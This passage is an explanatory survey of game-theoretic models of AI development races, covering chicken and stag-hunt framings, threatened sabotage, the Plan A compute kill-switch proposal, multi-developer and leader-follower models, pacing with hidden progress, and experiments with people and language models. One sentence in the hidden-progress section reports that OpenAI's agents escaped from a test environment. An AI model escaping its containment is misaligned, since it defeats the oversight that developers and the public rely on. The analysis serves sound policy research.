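A developer could use the danger of a mutual race in this way, by continuing until its rival backs down. But Schelling's passenger can end the danger by rowing, whereas a developer that backs down still faces any risk from the winner's AI.

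### Why reassurance can backfire

Suppose A becomes 90% sure that B will hold back. In the chicken example, racing is then worth 0.27 to A on average and holding back is worth −0.14, so A races. In the stag hunt where the risk of catastrophe is 20% whether one or both race, the same belief makes racing worth about −1.1 and holding back about −0.3, so A holds back.

In chicken, A holds back only if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is below 44%. Costly signals of restraint that help in a stag hunt, such as postponing a large training run, could therefore encourage a rival in chicken to speed up. A company that pauses alone might reassure its rivals or embolden them, depending on which game they think they are playing.

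In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström found a similar reversal in the effects of provocation. As in their earlier model of arms races, each of two countries knows its own cost of aggression, c, but not its rival's. Being aggressive towards a peaceful rival brings a benefit μ, and being peaceful towards an aggressive one brings a loss d. If both are peaceful, each gets 0.

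Temptation is therefore μ − c, and fear is d − c. Countries whose costs lie between μ and d have stag hunt preferences if d is greater and chicken preferences if μ is greater. In both cases, some countries have costs so low that they are always aggressive, and others have costs so high that they are always peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who knows country A's cost and can make a public statement before the countries choose. Everyone knows what the extremist wants, and the extremist loses nothing by speaking. The statement can still influence the countries' choices, because the extremist's decision to speak reveals something about that cost.

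In the stag hunt version, an extremist who wants A to be aggressive, a "provocateur", can cause a conflict. The provocateur speaks out only when A is a moderate, meaning that it would otherwise have been peaceful but could be frightened into aggression. B responds by becoming aggressive unless its costs are very high, and A becomes aggressive because it expects this. The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A isn't a moderate. Both countries would be better off without the provocateur, even if A was aggressive to begin with.

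A pacifist has no effect in the stag hunt version because they would always send the message most likely to keep B peaceful, and B learns nothing from a message it would hear regardless.

In chicken, a provocateur has no effect, because anything that made B more aggressive would make A more likely to back down. But a pacifist can influence both countries by holding what Baliga and Sjöström call a "peace rally". The rally takes place when A would otherwise have been aggressive but would back down if it expected B to be aggressive. B infers from the rally that A will yield, so B becomes more aggressive, and A does yield. This benefits B at A's expense, and may make conflict more or less likely overall.

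If AI developers are in a stag hunt, a loud call for a country to rush to superintelligence could frighten both sides into racing. If they are in chicken, a campaign for one country to slow down could encourage the other to race. These arguments apply only when statements change what each side expects but not the payoffs, which a campaign that led to a treaty with penalties would also change. The 2026 open letter on pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, asks the US government to support an international effort, so it is less open to the objection that it would encourage the other side to race than a call for one country to stop.

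Governments may not know which version of the game they are playing. Baliga and Sjöström point out that people disagreed throughout the Cold War about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive. They also cite a distinction between the spiral of fear that preceded the First World War and the failure to deter Hitler before the Second. Reassurance might have helped in 1914 but would have been the wrong response in the 1930s.

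### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. Rivals' responses could range from spying and covert interference to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities.

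Such a confrontation can be a game of chicken. The builder can stop or continue, and its rival can accept defeat or attack. If the builder continues and the rival attacks, the result could be a war that both consider the worst outcome. *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2017) disputes Schelling's account of deterrence. One long-standing problem with using chicken to explain deterrence is that a state that fears war more than defeat has no reason to carry out its threat, so a builder that knew this could ignore the threat.

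Sabotage is therefore a better deterrent if the rival would rather attack than lose. Suppose defeat is worth −1.4 to the rival, as in the matrix, and war is worth −10. If sabotage always stopped the builder, and the rival's payoff was 0 unless war followed, the rival would prefer to attack if the chance of war was below 14%. If sabotage worked only half the time, the chance of war would have to be below about 7.5%.

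The builder can be better off stopping even if it isn't certain that its rival will attack. Suppose it expects to gain 0.5 if its rival leaves it alone and nothing if sabotage succeeds. If sabotage would always succeed but carried a 10% chance of a war worth −10 to both sides, the builder would do better to stop once it thought the chance of an attack was more than one in three.

A rival also has to notice the project before the builder gains a decisive advantage, or it will be too late for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to spy on each other's AI projects. But a data centre that serves ordinary customers may look much like one training a dangerous system, and a breakthrough in algorithms may not be visible at all.

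Even a rival that can see everything has to decide when to act. AI can advance in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Schelling notes that a threat to retaliate is less convincing if the adversary proceeds in "moderate bites". Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI. One possible red line is AI that rapidly improves itself with little human involvement, but companies could approach it by handing AI a little more of the research each month.

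Deterring an action is also easier than reversing one. In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across a road can let the other driver decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to threaten a collision, which is much harder to make believable. Deterring a state from starting a project is like blocking the road. Once the project is under way, rivals have to make the state stop, which is like trying to get the parked car to move.

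The builder might retaliate against sabotage, or attack first to prevent it. Schelling describes a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Each might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance and putting data centres far from cities. A limited attack would then be less likely to start a war, but states might also be quicker to attack if they thought doing so was safe.

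### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, proposes making this kind of threat safer by building it into an agreement between the United States and China. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the agreement has to work even if the two countries don't trust each other.

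The United States and China would each give the other a way to disable its new computing power if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its new data centres in Canada, according to a summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Either country could then destroy the other's data centres without killing anyone or attacking its territory.

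This helps make the threat credible, since a state is more likely to carry out a threat when it has little to lose by doing so. It also makes detection easier. According to the interview summary, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects.

But Plan A could make a race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed and the kill switches failed. Forethought compares the computing power that countries would accumulate during the delay to dry tinder. Once they stopped cooperating, they could use it to improve AI much faster than they could have without the agreement.

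How much the extra chips matter depends on how dangerous AI would have been without them. Forethought reasons that if a rapid takeoff already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times faster could add little risk. If the risk was 10%, because limited computing power would have prevented a rapid takeoff, the extra chips could make things much worse. The agreement therefore depends on each side being able to destroy the other's new chips before the other can use them.

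### Would a developer really yield?

The main weakness of the chicken model is that a developer may see little point in yielding if it expects its rival to cause a catastrophe anyway. Suppose the risk is 20% if the rival races alone and 25% if both race. By yielding, a developer would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.45 with the stakes used here. But it would also exchange an even chance of winning for near-certain defeat, a loss of 0.8. It would therefore race if its rival did. Since a 20% risk is also enough to stop it from racing if its rival pauses, the game is a stag hunt.

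A developer may find defeat unacceptable even when yielding would greatly reduce the danger. In the chicken example, defeat is as bad as winning is good. If defeat were more than about 1.7 times as bad as winning is good, the developer would race even when its rival was racing, although doing so raises the risk from 5% to 20%, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

Cold War thinkers disagreed about a similar choice. Baliga and Sjöström quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who considered Communist domination a lesser evil than human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the opposite slogan, "Better dead than Red", and warn that some officials might risk extinction if they thought the alternative was losing. A developer that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even less reason to yield.

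Companies may find defeat easier to accept than states do, since a company that loses the race can still sell other products or copy the winner. But a company that counts only its own profits has less to lose from a catastrophe, so it has less reason to fear a mutual race.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to the idea that yielding can make everyone safer. A developer that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster, because the rival may slow down as the danger grows. The more a developer expects this, the less it has to fear from yielding. But it also has reason to hide its willingness to yield, because a rival that knew about it could safely race.

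## More than two developers, and developers in unequal positions

A developer with several rivals may have to trust all of them. In the stag hunt where the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a developer with one rival holds back if it is at least 44% confident that the rival will too. If it has three rivals, and any one of them could spoil restraint by racing, it must be at least 44% confident that all three will hold back. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 76% confident in each one, because 0.76³ is about 0.44.

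| Rivals that must all hold back | Confidence needed in each (20% risk) | Confidence needed in each (12% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 81% |
| 2 | 67% | 90% |
| 3 | 76% | 93% |
| 9 | 91% | 98% |

These figures are based on the two-player payoffs. In a larger race each entrant is less likely to win, so a developer gains less by joining. Allowing for this only lowers the 76% to about 75%.

The assumption that rivals decide independently matters more. A new law or an alarming accident could move them all in the same direction. If all three were certain to make the same choice, 44% confidence would again be enough. A developer that sees a 40% chance of its three rivals signing a binding agreement needs only about 42% confidence in each of them if the agreement falls through.

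Extra rivals don't change a developer's choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each developer races anyway. In chicken, the developers have to settle which one of them races, and a developer that yields achieves little if two others race.

### When a few developers are enough

A developer only has to trust the rivals that could do serious damage. If it has nine rivals but only two can build dangerous AI, it needs to be 67% sure of each of those two, rather than 91% sure of each of the nine. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model on these grounds, arguing that the computing infrastructure and talent needed for superintelligence are concentrated. Tan also models two players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be in the race too.

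Restraint is also easier if it still works when one developer defects. If a developer with three rivals needs only two of them to hold back, rather than all three, the confidence it needs in each falls from 76% to 46% when the risk is 20%, and from 93% to 73% when the risk is 12%.

Open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to download and modify, are a hard case. Suppose one of them stays outside an agreement and is six months behind the frontier. It catches up in six months if the members stop, or in a year if they continue at half speed. It would take longer if it had been relying on the members' research, because its own progress would then slow as well.

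Publishing a model also adds potential racers whom no agreement covers, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. But most people who download it can't afford to train a more capable successor, so they count as rivals only if the danger comes from modified versions of existing models rather than from the next frontier model.

A few influential developers might also lead the rest by example. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of up to about 1,000 developers. Each developer chose safe or unsafe development, raced against its neighbours in a network, and tended to copy neighbours that earned more.

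When all developers had the same number of neighbours, the network made almost no difference. When a few had far more connections than the rest, unsafe development became less common. In races where the final prize was far off, one always-safe developer in the best-connected position was usually enough to make the whole population safe. When the prize was close, it took more of them.

This depends on well-connected developers earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit largely disappeared. In their model, a disaster also harms only the developers that took the risk. The simulations therefore give some reason to think that safe practices could spread from large companies to small ones, but they don't cover the case in which one reckless developer endangers everybody.

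### More teams, more enmity and more information

The "race to the bottom" argument comes from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which allows any number of teams. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster.

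A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more winning the race depends on skill rather than on taking risks.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second-best by a gap Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can only overtake it with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader has to lower its safety level to Δ/e, where the second team no longer gains by overtaking. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster, and a leader only 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk.

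With more teams, the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. If µ is 1, the average gap between the top two is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At full enmity, the average risk of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases, with µ still at 1.

| Enmity (e) | What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
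|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Only their own | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the risk. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, full enmity produces something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each team would have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both were completely safe, but each gains by cutting its safety a little, and they end up with an expected payoff of 0.25 each. If enmity is 0.5, neither gains by cutting its safety.

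Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues think real AI teams may be in this position of not knowing, because a team can know its own resources without knowing how hard AI is to build.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

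None of these percentages is a forecast, since nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real developers. The model also makes caution less attractive than it might be, because teams would take fewer risks if they had more to lose from a disaster. In the model, a disaster can be no worse for a team than a hated rival's success, whereas in the stag hunt examples it is nine times as bad as losing.

### What later models changed

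*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice of safety level with a race over many rounds, in which teams choose safe or unsafe development and imitate successful teams. When the prize is close and unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, two-team races produce a dilemma if the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In this range, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all teams developed safely. The range widens with more teams, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

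Han and colleagues find that teams can be too cautious when the prize is far off. If the risk is low, society may gain from faster development than the teams choose. Adding teams therefore strengthens the case for safety rules only if the prize is near.

The finding about information has also become less clear-cut. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races in which states trade safety against performance. These races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. They find that learning about a rival's capabilities can increase or reduce the risk. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety.

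The number of developers may matter even if their total resources stay the same. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, as Gan summarizes it, splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players in their model, but they infer this from Armstrong and colleagues and haven't tested it.

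### Leaders and followers

A leader and a follower can be in different games. Roussel and colleagues describe their positions with four quantities:

- The **capability gap**, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The **winner's advantage**, W, is how much more a safe winner gets than a safe loser. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so the winner takes everything if W is 1.
- The **cost of lost control**, C, falls on both states, whichever of them caused it. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
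- The **uncertainty**, σ, determines how much a lead is worth. The larger it is, the more the result depends on luck.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them. Racing shifts the gap by 0.15 in a state's favor, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. With σ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If it pauses while the follower races, its lead shrinks to 0.05 and its chance of winning falls to 62%.

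Let p be the rival's chance of winning on equal terms. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas for the two thresholds simplify as follows:

- A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is at least 5.18p − 1.
- It pauses even against a racing rival if C is at least 19.73p − 1.

Both thresholds are lower for the leader, because its rival is less likely to win. The table shows what happens at three different gaps.

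| Gap | Both race ("Preemption") | Each pauses only if the other does ("Trust") | Only the leader pauses ("Subversion") | Both pause ("Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A gap between the two states makes the follower less willing to hold back than an equal rival would be, because it has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. The gap also makes the leader more willing to pause alone. Once the gap exceeds about 0.13, no value of C puts the two states in a stag hunt, so building trust between them wouldn't help.

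Suppose the gap is 0.2 and C is 2. If the leader pauses, the follower expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. The leader knows this and pauses anyway, because it expects 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing. The follower's racing risks a loss of control only if the follower wins, so the overall risk is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

The follower's threshold for joining a pause rises with the gap but levels off at about 4.2, because a follower with almost no chance of winning also has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. So even a very large gap doesn't make the follower give up.

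These results depend heavily on the assumption that a leader can pause and still reach superintelligence first. If halting meant certain defeat by a racing follower, a leader in a winner-takes-all contest would never halt alone, however large C was, because the risk of losing control would be 15% either way.

A smaller prize makes both states more cautious. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the follower in the last row joins the pause when C reaches 2.2 instead of 3.6. More uncertainty has a similar effect. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.8, and each pauses regardless of what the other does once C reaches about 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides which one. They interpret it instead as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

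They don't claim that states have reached any of these thresholds. In their essay about the model, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), they write that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they fear losing.

Other models suggest that a follower's behaviour depends on how hostile and capable it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and very hostile follower may cut corners on safety while it is still behind.

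Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

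### Falling behind in the laboratory

These models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people actually behave. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

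The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, or the two split it if they were level. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Each round is a deadlock, but the risk of a setback can turn the whole race into a different game. The table shows the expected payoffs, in units of 2p, if each player must be either always safe or always unsafe.

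| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

Between about 13% and 51%, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, a player would need to be about 68% confident that its rival would act safely before doing so itself. At 90%, it would need to be only about 3% confident.

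In practice, players could change their choice each round. A player who was unsafe once and safe from then on would finish half a step ahead of a rival who was always safe, and would win the whole prize at little risk. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium when players can also copy their rival's last choice. At a maximum risk of 90%, starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare.

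The participants were much less sensitive to risk than these calculations suggest. They chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted a difference between the two higher levels and found none. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. After a round in which a player had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe (coefficient 0.607). This would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65%. In the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

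The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% (coefficient −0.296), and each step behind increased them correspondingly. This result was barely statistically significant, and it came from an analysis the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. Players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival did not show this caution when ahead. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate these situations, position had no clear effect.

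The setbacks also did not affect players who lost the race. A reckless leader therefore posed no danger to a follower in this game, but it would if a catastrophe harmed everyone.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (August 2026) put language models into the same race. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the models made unsafe choices between 17% of the time (GPT-5-nano) and 83% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Claude Sonnet 5 made them 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and the human participants 56%.

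These averages don't show how differently the models played. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every level of risk. The human players' choices varied more than any single model's.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of the same model. Their rules make restraint harder in larger groups. The players share a market of fixed size and split the final prize if all are safe, so mutual restraint is worth less to each player as the group grows. A player that is unsafe while the rest are safe still wins the whole prize. If players stick to one choice throughout the race, a player gains by being the only unsafe one until the maximum risk reaches about 51% with two players, 69% with three and 83% with five.

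The models' choices didn't follow this pattern.

| Model | Unsafe choices, three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Pham and colleagues caution that these figures don't isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of players. The models may also have misunderstood the game. When the researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time.

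GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano made them about 85% of the time in any position. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's company as run by someone who liked risk, leaders became the least safe instead. Pham and colleagues think this may be because unsafe players move faster and so tend to become leaders. If so, it would be hard to tell from such data how being ahead affects a player's choices.

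The description of the executive had a much larger effect than position did. Changing it from most cautious to most risk-loving raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

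## Restraint when the race unfolds over time

Players in the laboratory race could see what their rival had just done and change course in the next round, which the two-by-two games don't allow. A real developer can also slow down, watch how its rival responds and speed up again. This can make restraint much easier to sustain, if the developer can see the rival's response soon enough.

### Racing and pacing

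Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms choose a speed between zero and one and are safe as long as they don't outpace safety research. The details that matter here are:

- **Capability.** A firm at speed one gains one unit of capability per unit of time.
- **Safety.** The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at rate g, which is less than one.
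- **Risk.** When the more capable firm is above the threshold, disaster arrives at a hazard rate that stays constant or grows with the distance. A hazard of 0.9 means roughly a 0.9% chance of disaster in each hundredth of a unit of time.
- **Profit.** A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

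Suppose two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, meaning they advance at speed g, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without risk. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β until a disaster occurs. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate, and both firms prefer it if the hazard is lower than that amount.

Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. Slowing is worthwhile if the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α.

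These two cutoffs divide the model into three regimes. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same to the firms. The table applies their cutoffs to an example in which α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. The middle column shows which simple game the firms would face if the hazard were constant and each firm had to choose one speed and keep it for ever.

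| Effective hazard | If speeds are fixed for ever | If speeds are visible and adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Deadlock | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual pacing is not |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Stag hunt | Pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not |

In the lowest range, the firms are in a deadlock even when they can respond to each other, because both earn more from the race, though society may still lose from it. The middle range resembles a stag hunt. The highest range is closest to harmony, but only for a firm in the lead. A firm level with a committed racer can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because its rival still pushes the frontier forward.

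Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. If a firm's current rate of profit is 1, a permanent race is worth 0.3448 and permanent pacing is worth 0.4. If a leader on the safety threshold is 0.1 ahead and slows to speed g, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again without its lead, and the attempt to slow down is worth 0.3396, less than racing from the start.

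But if the rival starts pacing once the two are level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. To justify slowing down, the leader therefore needs only about 17% confidence that its rival will join it. The threshold is low because the slowdown is short and the leader can reverse it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, however, the leader gives up its lead. The follower races until it catches up, and both firms pace only after that. A company that wanted to slow down while staying ahead would be asking its rival to stay behind, which this strategy does not require.

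### How dangerous the race has to be

The example's parameters aren't estimates, but its cutoffs are easier to interpret as annual probabilities. Suppose a racing firm would double its profits every year if its rival stood still, a racing rival would cancel half of that growth, and a firm that develops safely advances at half of full speed. With a constant hazard, both firms would prefer the race unless it carried at least a 16% chance of disaster per year. A leader would slow down ahead of a rival committed to racing only if that annual chance was above 29%.

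Firms that care only about profit may therefore be in a deadlock even at risks that most people would find appalling. The first figure is much lower if the firms mostly take business from each other. If a racing rival would cancel nine tenths of the growth, both firms would prefer to pace once the risk passed about 3.4% a year, because they would lose little profit by slowing together.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, since firms can then advance quickly without running ahead of it. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the original example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But faster progress doesn't always rule out a race. If the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, so the danger builds up more slowly.

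Firms can also slow down too late. If they are already above the safety threshold, they have to pause and remain in danger until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms in the example would rather keep racing than pause for more than about 0.12 units of time. The pacing strategy is still an equilibrium, but if the required pause is longer than that, both firms race forever under it.

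### Why quick replies help

If speeds were fixed permanently, a constant hazard of 0.9 would give T = 0.417, R = 0.400, P = 0.345 and S = 0.256, which is a prisoner's dilemma. T is higher than R only because the lone racer's rival never responds. If the rival starts racing immediately, the first racer gets no head start and T falls to 0.345, the payoff from a mutual race. This is less than R, so each firm does better to pace for as long as its rival does.

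The threat to race is credible because racing is the best response to a racing rival. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to a race. RAND's repeated game relies on a similar threat, but AGI can arrive and end the game before a rival retaliates.

Experimental evidence suggests that people cooperate more when they can respond to each other quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired people anonymously for 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and earnings accumulated continuously. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. It was less than half as high when the minute was divided into eight rounds, and close to zero when players chose only once.

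Cooperation rose steadily as the rounds became shorter, and with one-second rounds it approached the level seen in continuous play. The payoffs still made defection tempting at any moment, but a defector had little time to profit before the other player responded. AI developers can't see each other's choices this clearly, and a training run takes much longer than a second to start or stop.

### Hidden progress

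Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between a company's internal and released models as a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, until the company deploys a capability, rivals don't see it and it produces neither profit nor risk.

A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for L units of time before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. The table shows what secret racing is worth in the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, compared with 0.400 for pacing.

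| Lag before the rival can respond | Value of secretly racing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |
| The rival never responds | 0.417 |

The critical lag, L*, is about 0.61. With a shorter lag the firms are in something like a stag hunt. With a longer one they are again tempted to race, and mutual pacing breaks down. L* depends heavily on the hazard. It is only about 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6, and it grows without limit as the hazard approaches 1. When the hazard is above 1, mutual pacing can be sustained at any lag, though a mutual race is also still an equilibrium.

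These lags can't be read as months because the example isn't fitted to real companies. The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is also doubtful, given that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. If undeployed models are dangerous, secret racing is less attractive than the table implies. But if a company can use them to speed up its own research, its hidden lead could grow faster than the game-theoretic model allows.

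Slow detection causes similar problems for agreements between states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that would be in a prisoner's dilemma without monitoring. If a catastrophe could happen before cheating is detected, or if the countries discount the future, a cheater loses less by being caught late, so deterrence requires more monitoring. Each country's gain from cooperation limits how much it will pay for that monitoring.

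### Waiting for the other to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can't restart once they stop. The danger in their model comes only from further development, so it ends when both firms stop.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race eventually ends. Once the technology is dangerous enough that a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen, either firm can stop and know that the other will follow. Competition may still lead them to develop the technology further than a monopolist would.

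When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival races on and the danger continues, so each would rather stop second. In the paper's main example, a mutual stop is worth 10 to each firm, racing for ever beside a stopped rival is worth 1.67, a permanent mutual race is worth 1.18, and stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt with much to gain from cooperation. Even so, racing for ever is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, which is 15 times as long as the average race lasts before disaster.

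When the firms detect each other's actions faster, both eventually stop, but each may hold out for a while in the hope that the other stops first. If detection is fast enough, the expected delay is of the same order as the detection lag.

Faster detection can do harm when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. The firms can cooperate by stopping together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also tempts a firm to break an agreement to stop together, because the firm can keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

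The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their example. Confidence here means the probability that the rival is willing to stop at all.

| Average detection lag | Confidence needed to stop together | Confidence needed to stop first | Result if confidence is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% | They may stop together or race for ever |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | They always race for ever |
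| 0.5 | 18% | 8% | Racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium |

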